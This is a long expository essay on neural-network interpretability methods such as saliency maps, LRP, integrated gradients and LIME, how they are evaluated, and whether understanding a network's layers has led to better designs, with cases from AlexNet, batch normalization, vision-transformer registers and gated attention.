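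The "exclusive or" network shows how the two methods can disagree. For the input (0.8, 0), h1 is 0.8, h2 is 0 and the output is 0.8. A small increase in either input would raise the output by the same amount, so both derivatives are 1. LRP assigns h1 a relevance of 0.8 because the whole output comes from h1. Since h1 is the sum of 0.8 and 0, x1 receives all of that relevance and x2 none.

| Method | x1 | x2 |
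|---|---|---|
| sensitivity | 1 | 1 |
| relevance | 0.8 | 0 |

Both rows are correct. Changing x2 would affect the output as much as changing x1, but x2 contributed nothing to the present output.

Relevance is also easy to misread. For the input (0.9, 0.3), the output is again 0.8, and LRP gives x1 a relevance of 0.6 and x2 a relevance of 0.2. Increasing x1 would lower the output, because h2 is now active, but someone might conclude from x1's positive relevance that it would raise the output.

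Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out another problem with derivatives. Take the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so sensitivity analysis gives no importance to the only input there is. Their method, *integrated gradients*, compares the input with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and follows a straight line from one to the other:

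contribution of input i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line)

With a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives 1, which is how much the function rises. In general, the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x is the input and x′ is the baseline. Computing the average takes between 20 and 300 derivative calculations.

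*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works with any classifier and does not use derivatives. For a photograph, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which patches are present, giving more importance to altered images that are closer to the original. The explanation is the set of patch weights, of which only a few, for example ten, may be nonzero.

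Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on new messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The high accuracy came from a quirk of the collection that would not carry over to other texts. This was a success for explanation methods, and it required no knowledge of layers. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older kind of model without the trained intermediate layers of a deep network.

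LIME's explanations depend partly on which altered inputs it randomly draws. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that the sampling adds uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

### Testing an explanation by removing inputs

Different methods produced different maps for the same prediction, and people tended to prefer the ones that matched their own idea of what mattered. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed a measurement instead. They replaced the region that a map ranked highest with random values, recorded the classifier's score, went on to the next region, and repeated this 100 times. If the map has found the regions that matter, the score should fall quickly. Their measure is the average fall over all steps:

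[sum over k from 0 to L of (original score − score after k replacements)] / (L + 1)

Suppose a score of 0.9 falls to 0.6 after one replacement and to 0.4 after two. The drops from the original score are 0 before any replacement, 0.3 after one and 0.5 after two, and their average is about 0.27. If replacing regions in the order given by a second map lowers the score to 0.8 and then to 0.4, the average is only 0.2, because that map ranked the more important region second.

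Each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, so 100 of them covered 15.7% of the image. Samek and colleagues tested LRP, the deconvolutional network, sensitivity analysis and a random order on 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP did best on all three, followed by the deconvolutional network. On one collection of scenes, sensitivity analysis did worse than the random order. The classifier had been trained on a different collection, and Samek and colleagues suggest that derivatives are especially unreliable on images unlike the training data.

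Samek and colleagues (2017) reported the same kind of test on 5,040 ImageNet photographs with GoogLeNet, a deeper network than AlexNet. The score fell much faster for regions selected using LRP than for those selected using sensitivity analysis. They also deleted words from 4,154 newsgroup messages, and accuracy again fell more when the words were selected using LRP. In a message about medicine, LRP marked "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as evidence against that topic. Sensitivity analysis cannot do this because it discards the sign.

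Most of the people who ran these tests had also developed LRP. They argue that the test doesn't favour LRP, since the measurement doesn't depend on how LRP divides up the score. But replacing a region with random values does suit a method designed to show where a score came from. Sensitivity analysis estimates what a small, well-chosen change would do, and Samek and colleagues acknowledge that it targets a slightly different problem.

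Sundararajan and colleagues objected more generally that a photograph with patches of random pixels looks like nothing in the training data, so its score may fall because the image is strange and not because the network has lost important evidence. Montavon and colleagues agreed that the result depends on how researchers remove the inputs, and recommended keeping the altered image as natural as possible. Researchers can instead check whether the highlighted pixels lie on the object, but sometimes the background matters too. In one photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf it was sitting on, and nobody could tell from the photograph alone whether that was a mistake.

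### Why a saliency map reveals little about layers

Most of these methods relate the input to the output without explaining what happens in between. LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Montavon and colleagues say they want a functional understanding of the model rather than an explanation of its inner workings. Sundararajan and colleagues require that an explanation method assign the same contributions in any two networks that give the same output for every input, however different their layers are.

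The requirement is reasonable for someone who only wants to know which inputs led to a prediction, but it rules out any information about how a particular network got there. The "exclusive or" network outputs 0 for both the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), so the contributions from integrated gradients must add up to zero. Since the two inputs play the same role, each gets zero. LRP gives the same result. Neither method therefore explains the one case that separates "exclusive or" from an ordinary "or". The intermediate activations are much more informative. Hidden unit h1 has an activation of 2, h2 has an activation of 1, and their effects on the output cancel out.

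LRP is a partial exception because it assigns relevance to every unit as it works backward from the output. Montavon and colleagues note that a researcher can keep only the relevance that passes through one chosen unit to see which parts of the image mattered by way of that unit. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize LRP because its results can depend on how the network is built, but that dependence is an advantage for someone who wants to understand a layer.

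### The demand for explanations

Most of the reasons people gave for wanting explanations did not require an understanding of layers either. Samek and colleagues listed four.

The first was *verification*. A model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. They did die less often, because hospitals treated them more intensively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed treatment, those patients might have lost the extra treatment that lowered their risk.

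The second reason given for explaining a system was *improvement*, since people need to know a system's weaknesses before they can fix them. This reason is the closest to Yosinski and colleagues' argument, and Samek and colleagues add that models are easier to improve when they are better understood. The supporting work they cite compares models that are equally accurate but rely on different features. In one such case, described by Montavon and colleagues, two classifiers recognized horses about equally well. LRP showed that the deep network relied on the horse's outline, while an older type of classifier relied mostly on a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse photographs. The explanation exposed a flaw in the data, which an engineer could fix by removing the tags, without learning anything about how to arrange a network's layers.

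The third reason to explain networks was to *learn from the system*. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, partly through a move that an expert said no human would play. Scientists likewise hoped to discover unknown patterns in their data by studying networks trained on it.

The fourth was *compliance with legislation*. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the European Union's new data protection rules would create a "right to explanation" for people affected by automated decisions. Samek and colleagues treated this right as settled law. Some lawyers disagreed, because the binding articles require only "meaningful information about the logic involved", while an explanation of an individual decision is mentioned in a non-binding introductory passage. Lipton asked what form the explanation should take and how anyone could prove that it was correct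 and not merely soothing. In February 2025 the EU's highest court decided, in a case about an automated credit check, that people are entitled to an understandable account of how their data led to the result, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

Military funding also helped the field grow. In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a four-year programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. The programme was meant to help users understand AI systems and judge when to trust them, which is a different aim from helping engineers design networks.

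### Criticism at the time

In 2016, Lipton objected to undefined terms and also warned that explanations could mislead. A saliency map holds only for one exact input, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. This can happen in a ReLU network because the derivatives jump when the input crosses into another linear region.

Lipton also worried that if developers choose the explanations people find most convincing, they may end up with ones that are plausible but wrong. He compares this to university admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to qualities like "leadership" that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He asks researchers who explain a model after the fact to state a clear objective and give evidence that their explanations achieve it.

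In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described three ways to evaluate explanations. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do their real task with the explanations. In a *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simplified task, which helps when the intended users are hard to recruit. A *functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and measures a substitute for usefulness. They add that an evaluation should match what the researchers claim.

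By this standard, the test of removing inputs is functionally grounded. It can rank maps but cannot show that anyone benefits from them. Ribeiro and colleagues went further by giving LIME's explanations to people without expertise in machine learning, who could then tell which of two classifiers would generalize better and could improve a poor one by choosing better inputs. Testing the 2015 claim that understanding layers leads to better networks would require an application-grounded test, in which engineers with and without the pictures try to improve the same network. Yosinski and colleagues report no such test.

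### What later tests found

Two papers in 2018 examined whether the clearest pictures depended at all on what a network had learned. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) studied the deconvolutional network and its successor, *guided backpropagation*, which computes ordinary derivatives but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. Both methods produce much sharper pictures than sensitivity analysis, and Nie and colleagues showed that they do so largely by copying the input image.

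A network can copy an image without having learned anything. For example, when the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are applied to the two-pixel patch (1, 0), only the first two give a positive sum and pass the ReLU. These two filters add up to (2, 0), a brighter version of the patch. With many random filters, the active ones have little in common except some resemblance to the patch, so everything else averages out when they are added. Ordinary derivatives avoid this copying because some filters count for a class and others against it. If the first filter has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, the result is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. Setting negative values to zero in the backward pass removes this subtraction.

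The deconvolutional network ignores which units were active in the forward pass, but it uses the recorded positions of the maxima, and the largest activation in a block usually belongs to an active unit. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in a small network with random weights, where the method produced noise without pooling and a recognizable cat once they added pooling.

When researchers asked for the explanation of a different class in a trained VGG-16, the explanation picture for a tabby cat hardly changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the network then called it a busby, a tall fur hat. The sensitivity analysis map changed a great deal after this alteration, but the pictures from the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same.

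This copying is a serious problem for anyone who uses such pictures to explain a class prediction. It matters less for Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, because they mostly started from one activation in an intermediate layer, while Nie and colleagues started from the class scores. The copy is also only partial, since training determines which patches appear in the picture, and the grey-square experiment is separate evidence that the pictures show the right part of the photograph. But Zeiler and Fergus took the prominent eyes and noses in their pictures of dogs as a sign that these parts help to tell classes apart. Sharp detail is weak evidence for that if the method tends to copy detail anyway.

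*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that work for any saliency method. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A map that stays the same under these changes can't help anyone find out what a network has learned.

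Plain derivatives and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by how strongly they affect a class, then adds them up into a coarse map. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program with no trained network that marks sudden changes in brightness.

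Integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized many of the network's layers. But the signs of the values became unrelated to those in the original map almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The method multiplies derivatives by the input, so the input's shape appears in the maps. In an image of a white digit on a black background, for example, every background pixel is zero, so the product there is zero whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP, but they note that one version of it is equivalent to multiplying derivatives by the input in ReLU networks without biases, so it probably has the same weakness.

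These results complicate the ranking by Samek and colleagues. Plain derivatives came last when they removed the highest-ranked inputs, but passed the tests with random weights and labels. The deconvolutional network came second, although it largely copies the image. A map that only outlines the main object could do well in the removal test, because destroying the object lowers the network's score regardless of why the method highlighted it.

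The tests with random weights also have weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. Its experiments used images that contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation now passed. Its maps highlighted the object that each network had learned to name and differed from those of a random network. Photographs with one main object may have made the method look worse than it is, since a good map and a bad one will both highlight that object. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since a program that drew a new random map each time would pass because its maps for the trained and random networks would differ.

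### The methods in 2025 and 2026

The checks have outlasted some of the methods they were designed to test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes both tests by Adebayo and colleagues and concludes that methods which fail them cannot effectively help people understand a model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weights test to HiT, an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of an image matters. When the researchers randomized HiT's weights, its maps of patch importance changed greatly, and they took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and such maps can still highlight the wrong regions.

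For language models, researchers have applied several of the old ideas to intermediate units rather than pixels. Yosinski and colleagues multiplied a pixel's value by its derivative to estimate how much the pixel contributes. The same calculation now gives a quick estimate of the effect of activation patching for each unit in a model. The derivative can change between the original activation and its replacement, so careful researchers check the most important units by actually replacing their activations. Similarly, where earlier researchers optimized an image to activate a unit, Tigges and colleagues use AI agents that write text to activate one. Unlike the optimized images, the text is readable without a regularizer.

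## Whether understanding layers leads to better network designs

The evidence on whether understanding layers helps designers consists of individual designs and accounts of how people arrived at them. These accounts can support the weak version of the claim that understanding layers leads to better designs, but they support the strong version only where someone also used trial and error on the same problem.

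### The redesign of AlexNet

Yosinski and colleagues gave the example of Zeiler and Fergus, who found two faults in AlexNet by looking at pictures of its first two layers. First-layer filters responded to very broad changes in the image or to very fine detail, with little in between. The second-layer pictures contained spurious patterns called aliasing, which Zeiler and Fergus traced to the first layer's *stride*, the number of pixels a filter moves at each step.

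AlexNet's first filters move four pixels at a time. If an image contains stripes that repeat every five pixels, a filter at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 samples them at points 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of their cycle. Its activations rise and fall once every 20 pixels, so the next layer receives a slow wave that is not in the image. The standard way to avoid this in signal processing is to take more than two samples per cycle, and a stride of two would take 2.5 samples per cycle of these stripes.

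Zeiler and Fergus cut the stride from four to two and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The new pictures showed no aliasing and fewer "dead" filters. The top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right class is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. They then changed the sizes of other layers, which no picture had suggested:

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
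|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained again by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| redesigned, half as many units in layers 6 and 7 | 40.2% | 17.6% |
| redesigned, twice as many units in layers 6 and 7 | 38.8% | 17.0% |
| redesigned, more channels in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |
| redesigned, with both enlargements | 38.3% | 16.9% |

The pictures evidently helped Zeiler and Fergus find a better network, but better filters may not account for the whole gain, because the redesigned network differs from AlexNet in other ways. Its second layer has a stride of two. Its layers 3 to 5 are densely connected, whereas Krizhevsky and colleagues had left out some of AlexNet's connections to split the network between two processors. The first layer's smaller stride also puts each filter at four times as many positions, so the layer does about 60% more multiplications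 even though its filters are smaller. Zeiler and Fergus don't report results that separate the effects of these changes.

Zeiler and Fergus also did not compare the redesign with an equal number of changes made blindly. The last four rows of the table are the closest to such a comparison, and one of those four changes lowered the error. We can't compare that with a success rate for changes guided by the pictures, because Zeiler and Fergus write that they explored different architectures but do not list any picture-led changes that failed. Krizhevsky and colleagues had already obtained about the same gain without insight into the layers, by averaging the predictions of five AlexNets. This reduced their top-5 error from 18.2% to 16.4%, but took five times the computation.

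The two faults were also in the layers closest to the pixels. Drawing a first-layer filter's weights as colours shows what it responds to, so doubts about deconvolutional pictures apply only to the second-layer fault. Zeiler and Fergus found dog faces and whole objects in deeper layers, but they report no design change based on those findings. The 2015 argument's standard example therefore provides very little evidence about whether knowing that channel 151 detects faces helps a designer.

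### From design to diagnosis

The claims for linear probes became more modest over time. In the abstract of the first version of their paper, in October 2016, Alain and Bengio wrote that a better understanding of intermediate layers has "direct consequences on the design" of models, but in the body they said they were not urging readers to adopt the modifications they had tested. In the abstract of the later version, they promised better intuition about models and a way to diagnose problems. They still hoped to influence design, writing in the last sentence that probes may guide the intuition of researchers who design networks.

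The experiments fit the later wording better. One concerns Inception v3, an image classifier. It has an auxiliary branch, which is a second set of output layers that starts partway through the network and helps to train it. Alain and Bengio used probes to test whether this branch learns faster than the main one, and found it slightly ahead. This gives some justification for a component that others had already invented.

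Another experiment used a deliberately bad network, with 128 layers of 128 units, to recognize handwritten digits. The network became trainable once a connection was added that skipped the first 64 layers. The loss then went down as it should, which gave a designer no reason to remove the skipped layers, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through them.

Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018) built *DeepEyes*, a tool for network designers to make this kind of diagnosis. The machine-learning experts they consulted found pictures of single filters hard to interpret in late layers, and unhelpful for deciding how many filters or layers a network needs. DeepEyes therefore shows how all the filters in a layer respond to many small patches of the input while the network is training.

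It first has to find layers that have settled down enough to be worth examining. For each patch, it divides every filter's activation by the total, which gives shares p1, p2, … that add up to 1, and computes the *perplexity*:

perplexity = e^(−(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + …))

The perplexity is roughly the number of filters that share the response. If only one of four filters responds, the perplexity is 1. If all four respond equally, it is 4, and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Once the distribution of perplexity over many patches stops changing, the user can look for filters that never respond, respond to everything, or duplicate each other.

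Pezzotti and colleagues examined a standard network for handwritten digits and found that ten of the 20 filters in its first layer hardly responded to anything, while several others responded to every patch. They cut the layer to ten filters and a later layer from 500 units to 100, which removed nearly four fifths of the parameters. Accuracy stayed at 98.2%. In a network that detects dividing cells in tumour images, they saw that the two classes were already well separated at the first fully connected layer, so they removed that layer. Accuracy stayed at 95.9%.

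In the tumour case, trial and error led to the same design as understanding the layers. When Pezzotti and colleagues told the network's designers what they had found, the designers replied that they had reached the same conclusions after "several blind modifications". The advantage of understanding was therefore the training runs it could have saved, and it is unknown how many that was. Trial and error can also easily find parts that a network doesn't need. Zeiler and Fergus found that AlexNet does about as well without layer 7 simply by removing it, and Pezzotti and colleagues did not check how accurate the digit network would be if filters were removed at random and it was retrained.

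DeepEyes made networks smaller without making them more accurate. It also revealed another face detector, this one in the fifth layer of an AlexNet that was to be retrained to recognize styles of photography. The detector was of little use for telling "romantic" from "vintage" photographs, since both often contain faces. Pezzotti and colleagues concluded that the layer needed to learn new patterns, but they don't report using this finding to improve a network.

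### Batch normalization and its disputed explanation

A design can succeed even if its inventors are wrong about why it works. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization*, soon became a default component of image networks. It acts on the weighted sum that enters each unit's nonlinear function. During training, the network processes examples in small batches, and for each unit it computes

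normalized x = (x − batch average) / (batch standard deviation)

It then multiplies the result by one trained number and adds another, so the network can undo the normalization where that helps. Suppose a unit's sums for four photographs are 1, 1, 5 and 5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalized values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If a change in the earlier layers turns the sums into 12, 12, 20 and 20, the normalized values stay the same.

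Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the method's success to this stability. Every training step changes the earlier layers, so the distribution of a later layer's inputs keeps changing and the layer has to keep readjusting. They called this change *internal covariate shift*. As evidence that normalization reduces it, they trained a small network on handwritten digits and showed that, with normalization, the inputs to one typical unit in the last intermediate layer drifted much less during training.

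The practical results were far more impressive than this evidence. A version of the Inception image classifier needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding batch normalization cut this to 13.3 million, and also raising the learning rate fivefold and making six other adjustments cut it to 2.1 million. The same increase in the learning rate made the original network's parameters grow without limit.

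In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. After each normalization they added random noise whose average and spread changed at every step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and better than the one without.

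The harmful shift may have been something other than a change in average and spread, so Santurkar and colleagues measured how much a layer's gradient, the list of derivatives for its parameters, changes when the layers before it take their training step. This change was about the same or larger with batch normalization, though it should have been smaller if batch normalization saved later layers from having to readjust. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear functions, there was almost no shift until they added batch normalization, which made the gradients before and after the earlier layers' step nearly unrelated but still improved training.

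Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so that a derivative remains a good guide over a longer step. The simplest example is the loss (k/2)w², where k measures how sharply it curves. Its derivative is kw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate ε gives

new w = (1 − εk)w

With k = 10 and ε = 0.3, each step multiplies w by −2, so w moves away from the minimum. With k = 2 and the same learning rate, each step multiplies w by 0.4, and w quickly approaches zero. Lower curvature therefore permits a larger learning rate, which had given Ioffe and Szegedy most of their gain in speed. Three other ways of normalizing activations smoothed the loss and helped training about as much, even though they let the distributions shift more than in an ordinary network. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the benefit of batch normalization might be "somewhat serendipitous".

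Other researchers accepted the evidence against covariate shift more readily than the alternative explanation, which was based on the shape of the loss. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) calls the evidence strong, but adds that a thorough conclusion about the shape of the loss would require knowing its curvature in every direction. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) reports a more specific explanation for networks with additive blocks, such as ResNet-50. In this account, batch normalization gives most blocks little weight early in training, so the network at first behaves like a shallower one.

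Batch normalization came from reasoning rather than luck. Researchers had known since the 1990s that networks train faster when their inputs have an average of zero and equal spread, and Ioffe and Szegedy extended this to intermediate layers. They also showed that, with batch normalization, doubling all of a layer's weights doesn't change its output, since the standard deviation doubles too, and argued that this would make high learning rates safer. This reasoning requires knowing how the calculation works, but not what any trained layer represents. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) later used the covariate-shift explanation to design a method that works even when a batch contains a single example. Evidently, an idea about intermediate layers can suggest good designs even if it is false, so a design's success is weak evidence that its designers understood the network.

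### Register tokens

Vision transformers provide the best evidence that looking inside a network can improve its design. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. In every layer, a step called attention lets each token collect information from the others. An extra token, the class token, gathers information about the whole image.

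Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, investigated why the model DINOv2, though better than its predecessor DINO at many tasks, was much worse when combined with LOST, a program that finds objects in photographs without labelled examples. Maps of DINOv2's attention had bright spots in empty parts of the background. The tokens at these spots had norms (the square root of the sum of their squared numbers) about ten times as large as the others. In the largest model, they made up 2.4% of all tokens. They appeared in the middle layers, only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training.

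The researchers then used linear probes to find out what the large tokens contained. The probes correctly identified an ordinary token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a large token's position only 22.8% of the time. Large tokens carried more information about the whole image. A probe identified the model of an aircraft from one large token in 79.1% of photographs, compared with 17.1% from one ordinary token. The large tokens also tended to sit on patches that looked like their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to recognize patches with little information of their own and to reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

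If so, giving the network some other storage should free the patches. They added four tokens that belong to no patch, called registers, trained the models again, and discarded the registers' contents at the output. The large patch tokens disappeared. In a model trained with one register, a probe on it identified aircraft 71.1% of the time, close to the 73.3% for large tokens in the same design without registers. The added token had taken over their role, as the explanation predicts. DINOv2 improved on each of these tasks:

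| Task | No registers | Four registers |
|---|---|---|
| classifying ImageNet photographs (accuracy) | 84.3% | 84.8% |
| outlining objects and regions (average overlap) | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| estimating depth (error) | 0.378 | 0.366 |
| finding objects with LOST (photographs with a correct location) | 35.3% | 55.4% |

This is much better evidence than the AlexNet redesign. The researchers stated what they thought the network was doing, changed one thing, and checked for the predicted effect inside the network as well as in the final score. The four registers add less than 2% to the computation, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gains.

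The benefits were uneven, though. Most of the improvement was in the task that had exposed the fault, and even there DINOv2 stayed below the 61.9% that the older DINO had reached. OpenCLIP, which was trained on images and captions, also lost its large tokens, but its score with LOST fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. The component itself did not come from understanding the fault, since Mikhail Burtsev and colleagues had added similar memory tokens to transformers in 2020 to improve translation. Darcet and colleagues contributed a reason to use them in vision models.

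The explanation has since changed. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds a register to a finished model and moves the activations of a few "register neurons" into it, with no further training. Using more than one such register makes almost no difference. Even in a model trained with four registers, a single constructed token reproduces most of their combined effect on the other tokens. The paper suggests that registers may mainly hold large activations, which is simpler than storing and processing information about the image. In this case, knowing which neurons were responsible led to a repair that takes less compute than the original one.

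Registers are still used in newer designs. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default and attributes clearer attention maps to registers together with a new way of encoding positions. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes classification accuracy with registers as the same as or better than without them, despite potential trade-offs.

### Gated attention

Language models have a similar oddity. In the attention step, the model computes for each token a weighted sum of the contents of that token and the ones before it. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when none of those contents are useful. Much of it then usually goes to the first token of the text, which researchers call an *attention sink*.

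A gate can remove the sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of the attention step by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token x:

gated output = output × sigmoid(xW), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

W is a trained matrix. When z is −3, the gate lets through about 5% of the output, so it can now remove most of the information a token has collected. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

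Qiu and colleagues found the gate by comparing more than 30 variants, not by seeing a fault and designing a cure, as happened with registers. The variants differed in where the gate sat, how many numbers it used and which function produced them. Their main test model has 15 billion parameters and uses about 2.5 billion of them for each token. They trained each version below on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity here measures how many equally likely next tokens the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

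| Change to the model | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| half as many attention heads again | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.5% |
| gate on each head's output | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.8% |
| the same, with one number per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.1% |
| gate on the contents before collection | 25 million | 5.820 | 59.2% |
| gate after the final matrix | 100 million | 6.017 | 59.4% |

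A head is one of several attention steps that run in parallel. The gate's position matters far more than the number of parameters it adds.

The explanation came afterwards. Ordinary attention uses one matrix to prepare each token's contents and another to process the weighted sum. With nothing nonlinear between them, the two matrices are equivalent to one, just as a network without nonlinear functions is equivalent to a single layer. A gate between the matrices prevents this, but a gate after the second does not, which would explain why the last row of the table shows almost no gain.

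Qiu and colleagues then tested the explanation by rescaling each head's output instead of gating it. This step is also nonlinear but adds almost no parameters, and it lowered perplexity to 5.847. A gate that could never close below one half reached only 5.900, so the ability to block most of the output evidently matters too. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of why removing attention sinks helps models handle texts longer than those they were trained on, but the effect is large. On a test with texts of about 128,000 tokens, the ordinary model scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8.

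Understanding did play some part in the gate's earlier history. In 2023 Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues used gates to remove extreme activations from smaller transformers, because these make it hard to store a model's numbers at lower precision. Their paper's title describes the method as "helping attention heads do nothing". The large comparison in 2025 showed where the gate works best and that it improves language models in general.

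### The case for trial and error

In the work on gated attention, trial and error produced both the design and much of the understanding. The failed variants were as informative as the successful one, because they showed that adding just any gate or extra parameters was not enough. A well-planned comparison of variants is one of the best ways to gain understanding, although Zeiler and Fergus had described trial and error as what remains when understanding is missing.

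Some successful designs have come without an explanation of why they work. One is SwiGLU, a gated layer now standard in many open language models. Noam Shazeer introduced it in 2020 after comparing several alternatives, and he attributed their success to "divine benevolence".

Programs can also search for better network designs. In 2017 Barret Zoph and colleagues at Google used one network to generate layouts for the blocks of another. Their program trained each candidate network on small photographs and used its accuracy to improve the next layouts. The result, NASNet, classified 82.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best network designed by people at the time. No one had to know what any intermediate layer represented, although people had chosen the overall plan and the operations the program could use.

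Scale can matter more than either search or insight. Qiu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters. On 400 billion tokens, the gate lowered its perplexity from 7.50 to 7.40. Training the model without the gate on almost nine times as much text, with slightly different settings, lowered perplexity to 6.18, and adding the gate lowered it further to 6.13. Someone with enough data and computing power could therefore have built a much better model without the gate than with the gate and less data. The two improvements can be combined, however, and the gate requires little extra computation.

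These cases count against the strong version of the claim, since search and scale have produced large improvements without knowledge of the layers, but they do not show that insight is useless. Each trial in a search requires training a network, and larger networks take more compute to train, so a correct explanation becomes more valuable as models grow. If Qiu and colleagues had known beforehand that the gate must sit between the two matrices, they could have skipped several of their variants. Registers also show that benchmarks can miss a fault. DINOv2 scored well on the usual tests, and its developers might not have fixed its background tokens if nobody had looked at them.

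A better design can also make a network easier to understand. Ordinary improvements from later years made the last layer of Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 almost fully readable. So when an improved network is also easier to understand, an engineer cannot conclude that understanding produced the improvement.

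## Whether understanding layers leads to better training

After engineers settle on a network's design, they still choose its training data, how long to train it and which parameters to update. Looking at the layers during training might help them catch faults, decide when a layer has trained long enough, or control what the network learns. Most of the evidence on controlling what networks learn dates from 2025 and 2026. In April 2026, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still criticized much research on the inside of language models for only observing them and leaving open how to use the findings to build better models.

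### Faults that the loss does not show

Engineers usually follow training by watching the loss, but the loss can fall normally while part of the network does nothing. This happened in the 128-layer network that Alain and Bengio probed. They had expected the second half to become useful first, and did not know whether the skipped first half would follow. It never did, and inspecting the parameters might not have revealed this, because the weights in that half were not zero. An engineer who knew those layers were unused could remove them or give them shorter connections of their own, though Alain and Bengio don't report trying either.

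Zeiler and Fergus did act on what they saw. While training their redesigned AlexNet, they looked at the first-layer filters and noticed that a few were much stronger than the rest. They then capped the size of every convolutional filter, measured by its root mean square:

RMS = √((w1² + w2² + … + wn²) / n)

Whenever a filter's RMS went above 0.1, they scaled all its weights down until the RMS was 0.1. A filter with weights 0.04, −0.04, 0.28 and −0.28 has an RMS of 0.2, so the cap halves each weight. The filter still responds to the same pattern, but half as strongly.

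Zeiler and Fergus call the cap crucial, especially in the first layer, where inputs range from about −128 to 128. They show that one filter dominates without it. This fault, like those in AlexNet's design, was close to the input. The paper gives no error rate for a network without the cap, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### The order in which layers settle

Zeiler and Fergus also followed a random selection of channels through training. At eight points between the first and the 64th pass through the data, they reconstructed what activated each channel most strongly. The lower layers settled within a few passes, but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50, so they argued for training until the whole network has converged. The pictures are a rough guide, because each shows only one activation and can change suddenly when a different photograph produces the strongest one.

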